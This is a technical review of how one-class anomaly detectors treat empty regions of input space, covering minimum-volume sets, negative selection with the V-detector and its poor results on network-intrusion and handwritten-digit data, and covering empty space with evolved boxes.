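# How one-class anomaly detectors represent regions of input space that contain no training data

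## Why training on normal data leaves empty space undecided

Anomaly detection finds inputs that deviate considerably from ordinary behaviour, such as a fraudulent card payment, odd vibrations in a jet engine, or a burst of network traffic from an attack. Each input is usually a list of measurements, called features. If each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the input space (the set of all possible inputs) is the unit square for two features and an n-dimensional cube for n features. Examples of ordinary behaviour, called normal data, tend to fill only a small part of this space. An anomaly is an input that the process behind the normal data did not produce, and it may appear anywhere in the space.

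Examples of anomalies are scarce and sometimes impossible to collect. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, give the example of machine faults, where an engineer would have to break a machine to get the data. Many detectors therefore train on normal data alone. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, trace this one-class training to a 1975 proposal for "single-class classification". They also explain that an ordinary classifier is no help here because, if its training data contain only one class, it will put every future input into that class.

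A detector's detection rate is the share of anomalies it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. A sample of normal data is enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but it contains no information about the detection rate, because that depends on what the detector does in unseen regions, the parts of input space that hold no training data.

### Four detectors with no training error

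Suppose that every normal training point lies in a box in the unit square, with both features between 0.2 and 0.4. The box has an area of 0.04. Suppose also that the engineers happen to have three known anomalies, at (0.7, 0.8), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7), all towards the top right corner.

One possible detector accepts every input whose two features sum to less than 1 and flags the rest. The normal points have sums of at most 0.8 and the known anomalies have sums of at least 1.5, so its training error is zero. Another detector accepts only inputs inside the box, and its training error is also zero. The two detectors give different results on nearly half of the square. For example, the first detector accepts an input at (0.9, 0.05), even though it resembles nothing in the training data.

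Without the three known anomalies, a detector that accepts the whole square also makes no training errors. At the other extreme, a detector that accepts only the exact training points makes no training errors either, but it would flag practically every later normal input. So zero training error is compatible with an accepted area of 0, 0.04, 0.5 or 1. Martí, Fansi-Tchango and colleagues (2016), in *Anomaly Detection with the Voronoi Diagram Evolutionary Algorithm*, accordingly add a separate requirement that a detector flag inputs from areas the training set did not cover, as well as label the training points correctly.

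Comparing the diagonal with the box requires an assumption about where anomalies fall. If they are equally likely to fall anywhere in the square, a detector's accepted area is its miss rate, so out of 1,000 anomalies the diagonal misses about 500 and the box about 40. Under a different assumption, the accepted area need not equal the miss rate. If all anomalies fall near (0.7, 0.1), the diagonal misses all of them and the box catches them all. If they all fall in the top right corner, both detectors catch every anomaly, and the diagonal's larger accepted area makes no difference.

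### From missed anomalies to accepted volume

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Write $P$ for the distribution of normal inputs and $\mu$ for the assumed distribution of anomalies, which the literature calls the reference measure. Write $G$ for the accepted region, the set of inputs that the detector calls normal. A false alarm is a normal input outside $G$, so the false alarm rate is $1-P(G)$. A missed anomaly is one that lands inside $G$, so the miss rate is $\mu(G)$. A user who can tolerate a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ wants the detector that misses least within that limit:

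$$\text{minimise } \mu(G) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(G) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

When $\mu$ is uniform, $\mu(G)$ is the fraction of the input space's volume that $G$ occupies. Missing the fewest anomalies at a fixed false alarm rate then means accepting the smallest volume, so the solution is the minimum-volume set. Davenport and colleagues derive it this way. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\alpha = 5\%$, the minimum-volume set is the interval from about −1.96 to 1.96. In several dimensions, the minimum-volume set of a Gaussian is an ellipsoid.

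The best region to accept depends on how many false alarms the user tolerates. Suppose the unit square is divided into 25 equal cells, each of area 0.04, with 90% of normal inputs in one cell, 6% in a second, and the remaining 4% spread evenly over the other 23. A user who tolerates 10% false alarms should accept only the first cell, and will miss 4% of uniformly distributed anomalies. Lowering the false alarm rate to 4% requires adding the second cell, which raises the miss rate to 8%. Each further cell adds four percentage points to the miss rate but lowers the false alarm rate by less than 0.2 points.

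The best detector thus takes cells in decreasing order of normal probability per unit of volume, and stops once it meets the false alarm limit. Probability per unit of volume is density, so the minimum-volume set is where the density of normal data exceeds some threshold. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) state this equivalence formally in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. They also name the premise behind it, the concentration assumption, which is that some small region holds most of the normal data, while anomalies need not be concentrated anywhere.

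One could estimate the whole density and then cut it at the threshold. Ruff and colleagues note that this takes more data than the task requires, because a full density defines an accepted region for every possible false alarm rate and the user wants only one. This is a good reason to fit the region directly.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, arrive at the same kind of region by putting a price on volume instead of a ceiling on false alarms. They call an input anomalous when the density of normal data there, measured relative to $\mu$, is at or below a threshold $\rho$. In the notation above, the quantity to minimise is

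$$R(G) = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,\bigl(1-P(G)\bigr) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\mu(G),$$

a weighted sum of the false alarm rate and the accepted volume. In the 25-cell square, $\rho = 1$ makes it right to accept two cells (a risk of 0.06, against 0.07 for one cell). Doubling the price to $\rho = 2$ reverses the order, with 0.060 for one cell and about 0.067 for two.

The formula is practical because one can estimate both terms without any real anomalies. The first term needs a held-out sample of normal data. For the second, one can draw artificial points from $\mu$ and count how many land in $G$, although with many features nearly all such points fall far from the data and carry little information. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, had already used uniformly generated points for tuning. Others had trained ordinary two-class classifiers to separate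 normal data from artificial outliers, as a rule of thumb. Steinwart and colleagues justified this approach by showing that if the artificial outliers come from $\mu$ and the weights match $\rho$, a classifier's accepted region approaches the correct one as its risk approaches the minimum.

### How far to trust the uniform assumption

All of this depends on the reference measure $\mu$, which is an assumption. Steinwart and colleagues state that the choice of $\mu$ is part of the definition of an anomaly, so changing $\mu$ while keeping the normal data fixed changes which inputs are anomalous. They add that many popular algorithms take $\mu$ to be uniform without stating it. A uniform $\mu$ still depends on the choice of coordinates, because replacing a feature with its logarithm changes which regions have large volume.

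Ruff and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as a default for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies. If engineers know how a machine typically fails, a detector whose reference measure includes this knowledge can catch more anomalies, provided the knowledge is right. The review also notes that, in raw images, a dog whose fur resembles a certain cat's in texture and colour can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of other breeds are. If cats are the normal data and dogs are the anomalies, the anomalies lie close to the normal data, and a small accepted volume is weak evidence that the detector will catch them.

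There is some evidence that the uniform assumption does little harm in practice. Davenport and colleagues trained on one class from each of five two-class benchmark data sets and treated the other class as anomalies. In some cases the estimated minimum-volume set did nearly as well as a classifier trained on both classes, and they conclude that the assumption is often quite robust. But the data sets had between 2 and 20 features, and the anomalies were not designed to look normal, as an attacker's inputs might be.

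The evidence for using a uniform model of computer attacks is mixed. Esponda, Forrest and Helman (2004), in *A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes*, defend it as the conservative choice when little is known about the form attacks will take. They report that it was sometimes sufficient in their earlier experiments, but that at other times satisfactory detection required a specific model of malicious behaviour. Accepted volume is best used to rank detectors when no better measure is available, and it does not predict how many anomalies a detector will miss in use.

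### Enclosing the data or covering the rest

A detector can define its accepted region by covering either the normal data or the space around it. In *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection...*, Stibor and Timmis compare these approaches using spheres. The first places a sphere around each normal training point and classifies an input as normal if it lies in at least one sphere. The second fills the rest of the cube-shaped input space with spheres that avoid the normal data, and classifies an input as an anomaly if it lies in at least one of them.

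Researchers in artificial immune systems call enclosing "positive selection" and covering "negative selection". The second term is named after the process by which the thymus destroys immune cells that react to the body's own proteins, so that the remaining cells react only to foreign material. Researchers in that field also call each covering shape a "detector", but in this report the word always means the whole system.

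A region determines its complement, so a perfect description of either one divides input space in the same way. Esponda and colleagues prove a result of this kind for strings of bits, where a perfect description is attainable. Suppose the normal sample consists of the three-bit strings 011 and 110, and each string is read through two overlapping windows, bits 1–2 and bits 2–3. In the sample, the first window contains the patterns 01 and 11, and the second contains 11 and 10. A positive scheme stores these four patterns and accepts a string if both of its windows match. It accepts 011 and 110, and also 010 and 111, which are not in the sample but are made up of patterns that are. A negative scheme stores the four patterns that never occurred (00 and 10 in the first window, 00 and 01 in the second) and flags a string if either window matches. It flags 000, 001, 100 and 101, the same strings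 that the positive scheme rejects.

The two schemes can still differ in how many patterns they store. Suppose the normal strings are random and each window is $r$ bits wide, with $2^r$ possible patterns. The probability that a given pattern is absent from a sample of $s$ strings is roughly $(1-2^{-r})^s$. The schemes store equally many patterns when this equals one half, which happens at about $s = 0.69 \times 2^r$, or 177 strings for eight-bit windows. The positive scheme stores fewer patterns below that number and more above it. Real normal data are far from random, and Esponda and colleagues grant that in most real problems the normal set is much smaller than its complement, which would seem to favour the positive scheme. They argue for the negative scheme partly because a single match is enough to raise the alarm, so the stored patterns can be spread across many machines that hardly need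 to communicate.

In continuous space neither approach is perfect, and the choice between them matters because they treat leftover space in opposite ways. An enclosing detector raises false alarms on inputs from any part of the normal region it fails to reach, while a covering detector accepts whatever falls in any part of the empty region it fails to reach. In the unit square, the space outside the normal box has an area of 0.96. If the covering shapes fill an area of only 0.90, the detector accepts 10% of the square instead of 4% and, under the uniform assumption, misses two and a half times as many anomalies as it would with full coverage.

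### Optimising several objectives at once

The weight $\rho$ combines false alarms and volume into one number, and the designer has to choose $\rho$ in advance. Designers often have more than two objectives, such as labelling known anomalies correctly, using few shapes, or fitting tightly around the data. Multi-objective optimisation treats these objectives separately and looks for good compromises among them.

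One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front. In the 25-cell square, the two objectives are to minimize false alarm rate and accepted volume, in that order in the scores below. Accepting one cell scores (10%, 4%) and accepting two scores (4%, 8%), so neither dominates the other. A detector that scores (5%, 50%) is not on the front, because the two-cell detector is better on both objectives. The detector that accepts everything scores (0%, 100%) and is on the front, because no detector that accepts less volume has a false alarm rate of zero. Being on the Pareto front therefore does not make a detector useful, and someone still has to choose among the detectors on it.

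Evolutionary algorithms suit this kind of problem because they work on a population of candidate solutions and can return many compromises from one run. Mutation makes small random changes to a candidate, and crossover combines parts of two parents into offspring. Selection then keeps some candidates and discards the rest. It can keep the highest-scoring candidates when there is one objective, but with several objectives there is no single score, so the algorithm needs another way to rank them.

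The standard answer is NSGA-II, introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). In each generation, $N$ parents produce $N$ offspring, and the algorithm pools all $2N$. It then performs a non-dominated sort, in which the candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front, those that are non-dominated once the first front is removed form the second, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation with whole fronts, in order, until it reaches one too large for the remaining places. Parents compete alongside their offspring, so a good solution is not lost merely because its offspring are worse.

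NSGA-II uses crowding distance to choose members from the front that does not fit. It sorts the front's members along each objective, measures the gap between each member's two neighbours, rescales the gaps so that the objectives are comparable, and adds them up. It keeps the members with the widest gaps first and treats those at either end of an objective as uncrowded, which keeps the population spread along the front. To select each parent, it draws two candidates at random and picks the better one, comparing them by front first and crowding second.

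The method can go wrong when one objective is much easier to attain than the rest, because the population may lose its diversity early and stagnate. *Progressively Adding Objectives* documents this failure in anomaly detection with the algorithm of Martí and colleagues, and proposes adding the objectives gradually.

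## Covering empty space with spheres: the V-detector

Negative selection began as a way to catch computer viruses. In 1994, Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues represented a computer's files as strings of bits and generated random strings to compare with them. Two strings matched if they agreed on enough consecutive bits. The researchers threw away every random string that matched an unmodified file, so a later match meant that a file had changed.

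Hofmeyr began applying the idea to network traffic in 1996, using addresses and port numbers as the strings, but it scaled badly. In *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, Stibor (2006) reviewed the published ways of generating the strings and found that their time or memory grew exponentially with the number of consecutive bits required for a match. Requiring fewer bits reduces the time or memory needed, but it leaves more strings that nothing can match. Stibor found that these gaps then appear far from the normal data, where a detector should raise an alarm.

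Researchers hoped to avoid the scaling problem by working with continuous measurements. González, Dasgupta and Niño (2003), in *A Randomized Real-Valued Negative Selection Algorithm*, covered the space around the normal data with spheres of equal radius, using an optimisation algorithm to spread them out. But it takes too many small spheres to fill large empty regions, and large spheres do not fit into narrow gaps near the data. Ji and Dasgupta (2004), in *Real-valued negative selection algorithm with variable-sized detectors*, let each sphere have its own radius, and called this method the V-detector.

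### Growing a sphere until it meets the data

The user of a V-detector sets two numbers. The self radius $r_s$ is a margin around each normal training point that the spheres must not enter ("self" is the immunologists' word for the body's own proteins, and here it means normal data). The target coverage $c_0$ is the share of the cube that the spheres should fill. Ji and Dasgupta, in *Augmented Negative Selection Algorithm with Variable-Coverage Detectors*, a companion paper from the same year, list the steps. The algorithm starts with no spheres and a count of zero, and then repeats the following:

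1. Draw a random point $x$ from the unit cube.
2. If $x$ lies inside an existing sphere, add one to the count. Stop if the count has reached $1/(1-c_0)$, and otherwise go back to step 1.
3. If $x$ lies outside every sphere, reset the count to zero and find the distance from $x$ to the nearest normal training point. Subtract the self radius to get a candidate radius, $r = \min_s \lVert x-s\rVert - r_s$.
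4. If $r > r_s$, add a sphere with centre $x$ and radius $r$. Otherwise discard $x$. Go back to step 1.

The algorithm also stops if it reaches a preset number of spheres, which was 1,000 in Ji and Dasgupta's experiments.

Suppose the self radius is 0.05 and the first random point in the unit square is (0.7, 0.6). If the nearest normal point is (0.3, 0.3), at a distance of 0.5, the new sphere (here a circle) has a radius of 0.45. The next sample, (0.9, 0.9), lies inside the circle, 0.36 from its centre, so the count rises to one. A sample at (0.1, 0.9) lies outside the circle, so the count returns to zero and this point becomes the centre of another circle. A sample at (0.33, 0.34) is 0.05 from the normal point, so its candidate radius is zero and the algorithm discards it.

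Part of the first circle lies outside the square, where no input can fall, and with many features nearly all of a sphere's volume can lie outside the cube. Every sphere also stops short of the normal training point nearest its centre, so it can detect an anomaly only if the anomaly is closer to the centre than that point is.

The self radius controls the balance between missed anomalies and false alarms. Ji and Dasgupta drew 100 training points from a cross-shaped normal region in the unit square, and another 100 from a ring-shaped one. A small self radius gave a high detection rate but many false alarms, because detector spheres fit into the gaps between training points. A large self radius lowered both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. They also describe a "boundary dilemma" that arises when a training point lies on the edge of the normal region. Half of the margin around that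 point then shields anomalies from detection, and the algorithm has no way to identify which points are on the edge.

### How much a run of covered samples can prove

Ji and Dasgupta base the stopping rule on an estimate of coverage. If one of $m$ random samples falls outside the spheres, a natural estimate of the coverage is $1-1/m$. They reason that if $m$ samples in a row fall inside, the coverage should be at least that high. A target of 99% thus requires 100 covered samples in a row, and a target of 80% requires five.

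Five covered samples in a row can easily happen by luck. If the spheres fill 70% of the square, the chance is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, and there is another chance after every uncovered sample. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, show the effect with nine normal points in the unit square and a self radius of 0.05. With a target of 80%, one run stopped after placing 26 spheres and another after 11, with the same data and settings. A run with a target of 99% placed 41. They conclude that consistent coverage requires a target close to 100%, which takes longer to reach.

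They put numbers on the problem a year later. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems as Antibody Recognition Regions*, treat the stopping rule as a case of Monte Carlo estimation, which measures a volume by the share of random points that land in it. If the spheres cover a fraction $p$ of the cube, the estimate from $N$ samples has variance $p(1-p)/N$, which is at most $1/(4N)$. Chebyshev's inequality, a bound on large deviations that holds for any distribution, then gives the number of samples that keeps the error within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

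$$N = \frac{1}{4\delta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating coverage to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence, requires 25,000 samples. The V-detector uses five samples for an 80% coverage target, and Stibor and colleagues put the possible error in that case at about 65 percentage points.

This bound is too low for the V-detector, because it allows for the worst case and does not account for every sample in the final run being covered. If the coverage is $p$, the probability of $m$ covered samples in a row is $p^m$. At 90% confidence, a single run of five therefore rules out only coverage below 63%, while a run of 100 rules out coverage below 97.7%. Repeated tries weaken both figures somewhat. The rule is still poor at a target coverage of 80% and fairly good at 99%, the level that Ji and Dasgupta had said appeared necessary.

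Neither calculation involves the number of features, so a hundred samples measure coverage as accurately in a 41-dimensional cube as in a square.

### Good results with four features

Ji and Dasgupta tested the V-detector on Fisher's iris data, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They treated one species as normal and the other two as anomalies. When versicolor was the normal species and half of its flowers were used for training, the V-detector caught 88.3% of the other species and raised false alarms on 8.4% of versicolor flowers. An earlier negative-selection method, which compared two features at a time, caught 96% but raised false alarms on 22.2%. It also needed 1,000 covering shapes, while the V-detector needed about 110 on average.

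They also tried air pollution records with 16 measurements each. All the real records were normal, so they made anomalies by moving some measurements outside the known normal range. This is an easy test, because a separate range check on each measurement would catch every such anomaly.

Stibor's thesis compared the V-detector's iris results with those of positive selection, which encloses the normal points in spheres, here all of one fixed radius. Trained on half the versicolor flowers, positive selection with a radius of 0.15 caught 92.0% of the other species with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. Both figures are better than the V-detector's, but Stibor used known anomalies to choose the best radius, while the V-detector ran with a self radius of 0.1 that Ji and Dasgupta call somewhat arbitrary. Stibor also tested positive selection on all 50 versicolor flowers, including the 25 in the training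 set, which it can never flag, so its false alarm rate on new flowers was about 7.6%.

On the iris data and a set of blood measurements, both with four features, both kinds of selection did better overall than the statistical methods in the thesis. One of those methods was the one-class support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that learns a boundary around most of the normal data. Stibor thought the iris data had too few examples for the SVM.

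Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, object that both kinds of selection need examples of anomalies to reach high accuracy, whereas the one-class SVM needs only normal data. This is true of how Stibor chose the radius, but anomalies are not always necessary. A held-out sample of normal data gives the false alarm rate for every radius, so a user who can tolerate 5% false alarms can pick a radius without seeing any anomalies. Known anomalies help the user decide whether a different false alarm rate would give a better trade-off between false alarms and missed anomalies.

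### Network attacks with 41 features

The V-detector did far worse on network traffic. Stibor and colleagues used the widely used KDD Cup 1999 data, which describes each network connection by 41 features, such as its protocol and the number of bytes sent. They drew 20 random subsets, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks. They replaced symbolic features with numbers and rescaled every feature to the range 0 to 1. They trained each method on a subset's normal connections, then used it to classify the whole subset. Because the V-detector places its spheres at random, they ran it 20 times on every subset.

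Stibor and colleagues ran the V-detector with the recommended coverage target of 99% and six self radii from 0.000005 to 0.1. It detected between 0.65% and 2.66% of attacks, depending on the radius, and stopped after placing about 1.4 spheres on average. The one-class SVM detected more than 99.7% of attacks, with a false alarm rate between 0.05% and 4.95%, depending on how many training points it could leave outside its boundary. Positive selection detected 100% of attacks at every radius except the largest, where it detected 99.99%, and it raised no false alarms.

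These results have a serious flaw, because the normal connections in each test were the ones the methods had trained on. Stibor and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on hyperspheres that this should be avoided. Positive selection puts a sphere around every training point, so its false alarm rate had to be zero. With a radius of 0.000005, it did little more than memorise the training data, and it would probably have flagged many new normal connections. The V-detector's false alarm rate of zero is equally uninformative, because its spheres cannot contain a training point.

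However, the flaw does not explain the V-detector's low detection rate, because none of the methods had trained on attacks and all of them were tested on the same ones.

The mix of attacks also limits what the high scores mean. About 98.9% of the attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which disable a system by overloading it. A method that caught all of these and nothing else would have a detection rate of about 98.9%. Attacks that gain an administrator's privileges made up 0.0013%, or about one for every two subsets, so catching or missing them has almost no effect on the overall detection rate.

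### Filling the cube and missing the attacks

In their paper on hyperspheres, Stibor and colleagues blame the failure on the geometry of spheres in many dimensions. The volume of an $n$-dimensional sphere with radius $r$ is

$$V(n,r) = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n}{2}+1\right)}\,r^n,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a radius of 1, the volume rises from 3.14 in two dimensions to about 5.3 in five, and then falls towards zero. It is 0.026 in 20 dimensions and about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ in 41. The largest sphere that fits inside the unit cube has a radius of 0.5. It fills 79% of a square, 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube, and almost nothing of a cube with 41 dimensions. A modest increase in radius has an enormous effect, though. A sphere of radius 3 in 41 dimensions has a volume of about $5.1 \times 10^{10}$, while the cube's volume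 is 1.

Most of a high-dimensional sphere's volume is also close to its surface. The share within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the surface is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^n.$$

The outer tenth of the radius accounts for 19% of a circle's area, but for 99.5% of the volume of a 50-dimensional sphere.

As the number of dimensions $n$ grows, the distance from the cube's centre to the middle of a face stays at 0.5, but the distance to a corner is $\sqrt{n}/2$, which is 3.2 in 41 dimensions. Stibor and colleagues therefore describe the cube's volume as concentrated in long "spikes" that reach out to the corners. They argue that one large sphere covers some of these spikes but misses most of them, so the V-detector stops while much of the cube is still uncovered.

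The formulas are correct, but the explanation conflicts with the stopping rule. With a target of 99%, the algorithm needs 100 covered samples in a row to stop. If the spheres left a tenth of the cube uncovered, the probability of this would be $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Yet the algorithm repeatedly stopped with only one or two spheres, so those spheres must have covered nearly the whole cube.

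Distances between random points lead to the same conclusion. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages $1/6$, so random points in the 41-dimensional unit cube are about $\sqrt{41/6} \approx 2.6$ apart, with little variation from pair to pair. A sphere of radius 3 around a random point in the cube covers roughly 96% of the cube.

The V-detector's spheres were probably slightly larger than that. In the normal connection that Stibor and colleagues print as an example, almost every feature is close to 0 or 1 after rescaling, so the connection lies near a corner of the cube. The squared difference between a random number and 0 (or 1) averages $1/3$, so a random centre is about $\sqrt{41/3} \approx 3.7$ from a corner, and somewhat less from the nearest of 9,727 normal connections. The average of 1.4 spheres is consistent with this estimate. If the first sphere covers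 99.5% of the cube, the next 100 samples all land inside it about 61% of the time, and the algorithm stops with one sphere.

The V-detector reached its coverage target and would have caught about 99% of anomalies spread uniformly over the cube. But it caught at most 2.66% of the real attacks, because nearly all of them lay in the small uncovered part. Coverage measured under a uniform distribution was clearly a poor guide to how many real attacks the detector would catch.

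Even a small uncovered volume can contain very unusual inputs. Suppose all normal data sit at the corner where every feature is 0. In the unit square, the points within 0.11 of that corner make up about 1% of the area. In the 41-dimensional unit cube, the points within 3 of the corner make up less than 1% of the volume. An input with nine features at 1 and the rest at 0 is exactly 3 from the corner, so a detector could cover 99% of the cube and still accept inputs with nine features at the opposite extreme from normal.

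The way the spheres grow makes this worse, because a sphere misses an attack whenever any one of the 9,727 normal connections is closer to the sphere's centre. With only one or two spheres, there are few chances to catch it. The detection rate also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.35 percentage points around a mean of 2.66% at the smallest self radius. This would be expected if most runs caught almost nothing and a few happened to catch a cluster of similar attacks.

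### Handwritten digits with 784 features

Stibor and Timmis later tested the V-detector on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 features, each. They trained a separate detector on each digit and treated the other nine as anomalies. They used a tenth of the images to save time but kept the training and test images separate, so this experiment does not have the flaw of the KDD Cup test.

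The V-detector never finished training. Stibor and Timmis used Ji's own program in two versions, with coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 99% and self radii from 0.1 to 7.5. They then cut the problem down to 60 training images of the digit 9 and 51 test images, and it still did not finish. The other methods produced these averages over the ten digits:

| Method in Stibor and Timmis | Setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
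|---|---|---|---|
| Positive selection, random training images | radius 6.2 | 88.2% | 15.6% |
| One-class SVM, random training images | $\nu = 0.15$ | 80.0% | 15.1% |
| Positive selection, random training images | radius 6.7 | 79.3% | 7.6% |
| One-class SVM, random training images | $\nu = 0.05$ | 69.2% | 7.0% |
| Positive selection, cluster averages | radius 6.2 | 76.7% | 2.8% |
| One-class SVM, random training images | $\nu = 0.01$ | 60.1% | 3.5% |

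Here $\nu$ is the fraction of training points that the SVM may leave outside its boundary. At similar false alarm rates, positive selection caught 8 to 17 percentage points more of the anomalies than the SVM. Positive selection took about two hours for one digit and one radius, while the SVM finished all the digits and settings in under five minutes.

Ji and Dasgupta argued that positive selection is unrealistic when the normal points outnumber the spheres a V-detector would need. Stibor and Timmis answered this objection by using k-means clustering, which groups similar points and replaces each group with its average, to shrink the training set to a tenth of its size. Positive selection then caught fewer anomalies at any given radius but raised far fewer false alarms.

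They explain the V-detector's failure by the same geometry of spikes and shells, and conclude that no reasonable number of spheres can fill the cube. This explanation does not hold at small self radii. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0, so a random point in the 784-dimensional cube is roughly 16 from any digit but only about 11.4 from another random point. With a self radius of 2.5 or less, the first sphere would have a radius of about 13 or more and would cover practically the entire cube. The 2004 stopping rule would then have ended training after one sphere, although the resulting detector would have been useless. The failure to finish at small self radii must have another cause, perhaps in the program or in the newer coverage test it used.

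Their explanation holds at larger self radii. Positive selection worked well with radii between 6.2 and 6.8, which suggests that a self radius in this range is about right for the digits. With a self radius of 6.5, each covering sphere would have a radius of only about 9 and would fill less than a billionth of the cube, so no computer could place enough of them. Both small and large self radii therefore cause problems for the V-detector on this data. A small radius lets one sphere cover the whole cube, and a radius large enough to include new images of the same digit makes it impossible to cover the rest.

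### Ji and Dasgupta's replies

Ji and Dasgupta replaced the simple stopping rule with a statistical one. Their 2005 paper, *Estimating the detector coverage in a negative selection algorithm*, presents a test that gives a confidence level for the estimated coverage and works with any covering shape. In *V-detector* (2009), they build statistical estimation into the generation of the spheres, so that the algorithm reaches its target coverage with a chosen probability. They call such coverage "probably adequate".

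This is a good remedy for the nine-point problem, where two runs with the same target produced very different covers. It requires a modest number of samples. For example, 230 covered samples in a row are enough to show with 90% confidence that a fixed set of spheres covers at least 99% of the cube. But a better estimate of coverage would not have helped with the network attacks, because the spheres already covered nearly all of the cube. It also did not help with the digits, where Stibor and Timmis used the 2005 test.

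Ji and Dasgupta (2006), in *Applicability issues of the real-valued negative selection algorithms*, respond to the criticism more broadly, arguing that many of the reported problems come from misusing the method or also affect other methods. They add that no method suits every data set and that the representation of the data matters a great deal.

The charge of improper use is partly justified for the nine-point test, because the erratic runs used a target of 80% and Ji and Dasgupta had recommended 99%. It is less justified for the network experiment, which used the recommended target and included their typical self radius of 0.1. As for general difficulties, high dimension alone does not make these problems unsolvable, even for a method as simple as positive selection, which places a sphere around each training point. Positive selection and the one-class SVM received the same features and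 scaling as the V-detector, and both separated the attacks from the normal connections. The digits are stronger evidence, because there both methods also kept false alarms low on new images.

Ji and Dasgupta's point about representation is more persuasive. They note that negative selection can use other distance measures, and a designer who knows which features matter could choose one that separates likely attacks from normal traffic. This would change which attacks the spheres reach, but under any distance measure, a sphere that stops at the nearest normal point would still miss every anomaly further from its centre than that point.

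*Negative Selection Algorithm for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) adapts covering spheres to training data that contain a few unlabelled anomalies. The original method cannot find these anomalies because it keeps its spheres away from every training point. The new version judges an input by sampling points in its neighbourhood, and combines several sets of spheres to even out the effects of random placement. In a comparison with 11 other well-established algorithms on 17 data sets, it was consistently among the best at finding the anomalies, but it also raised some extra false alarms. The comparison did not include recent deep-learning methods.

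## Covering empty space with evolved boxes and ellipsoids

A box can span the whole range of one feature and only a narrow slice of another, whereas a sphere must extend equally far in every feature. In *An immunity-based technique to characterize intrusions in computer networks*, Dasgupta and González (2002) covered the space around normal network traffic with boxes evolved with a genetic algorithm. González (2003) describes the same method in detail and then improves on it in *A Study of Artificial Immune Systems Applied to Anomaly Detection*.

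### Writing a box as a rule

A box has a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so it is equivalent to a rule:

$$\text{if } x_1\in[a_1,b_1] \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } x_n\in[a_n,b_n], \text{ then the input is an anomaly.}$$

The algorithm stores each rule as a list of $2n$ numbers. Crossover takes each number at random from one of two parents, and mutation shifts numbers by small random amounts.

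A useful box is large, stays clear of the normal data, and covers space that the other boxes have missed. González combines these requirements into one fitness score:

$$F(R) = \mathrm{vol}(R) - C\,N_v(R) - \sum_j \mathrm{vol}(R\cap R_j), \qquad \mathrm{vol}(R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i).$$

Here $N_v(R)$ is the number of normal training points that lie inside the box or within a distance $v$ of it, $C$ is the penalty for each such point, and the $R_j$ are the boxes that the algorithm has already chosen. (González's pseudocode would subtract only the last overlap, but the accompanying text describes an adjustment for all the chosen boxes.)

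In the earlier unit square example, every normal point lies between 0.2 and 0.4 on both features. With $v=0.05$ and $C=1$, a box over the right half of the square has a fitness of 0.5, because its area is 0.5 and it is at least 0.1 from the normal data. Moving its left edge from 0.5 to 0.38 increases its area to 0.62. But if three normal points then lie inside the box or within 0.05 of it, its fitness falls to $0.62-3=-2.38$.

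Suppose the algorithm keeps the right half and then considers the top half. This box also has an area of 0.5 and touches no normal data, but it shares a quarter of the square with the first box. Its fitness is therefore 0.25, which is the area it would add. The formula underestimates the added area when earlier boxes overlap each other inside the new one, because it subtracts their shared part more than once.

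No box in the unit cube has a volume above 1, so with $C=1$, covering one normal point is enough to cancel a box's reward for volume. González used this setting in the experiments with these boxes. A smaller $C$ would let a box cover a few normal points in exchange for more space. Steinwart and colleagues express the same trade-off with $\rho$, the weight they put on volume. Ignoring the margin, $N$ training points and a penalty of $C$ correspond to $\rho = 1/(CN)$. With $C=1$ and 5,000 training points, $\rho$ is 0.0002, so the search will leave a lot of empty space uncovered to avoid one false alarm on the training data.

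### Evolving many boxes and several margins

Even in the square, it takes four boxes to surround the normal data. An ordinary genetic algorithm is poor at finding such a set, because the fittest box leaves the most offspring and the population eventually consists of near-copies of it. Niching methods prevent this by keeping different kinds of solution in the population. The crowding distance in NSGA-II would not prevent it, because it spreads solutions over the objectives rather than the input space. Two boxes in opposite corners with equal volumes and no normal points have identical scores, so crowding distance does not favor keeping both.

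Dasgupta and González used sequential niching, which runs the genetic algorithm again for each new box. After each run, the algorithm keeps the best box if its fitness exceeds a minimum. The overlap penalty pushes later runs towards uncovered space. The search ends when it reaches a preset number of boxes, or after typically three to five failed runs in a row.

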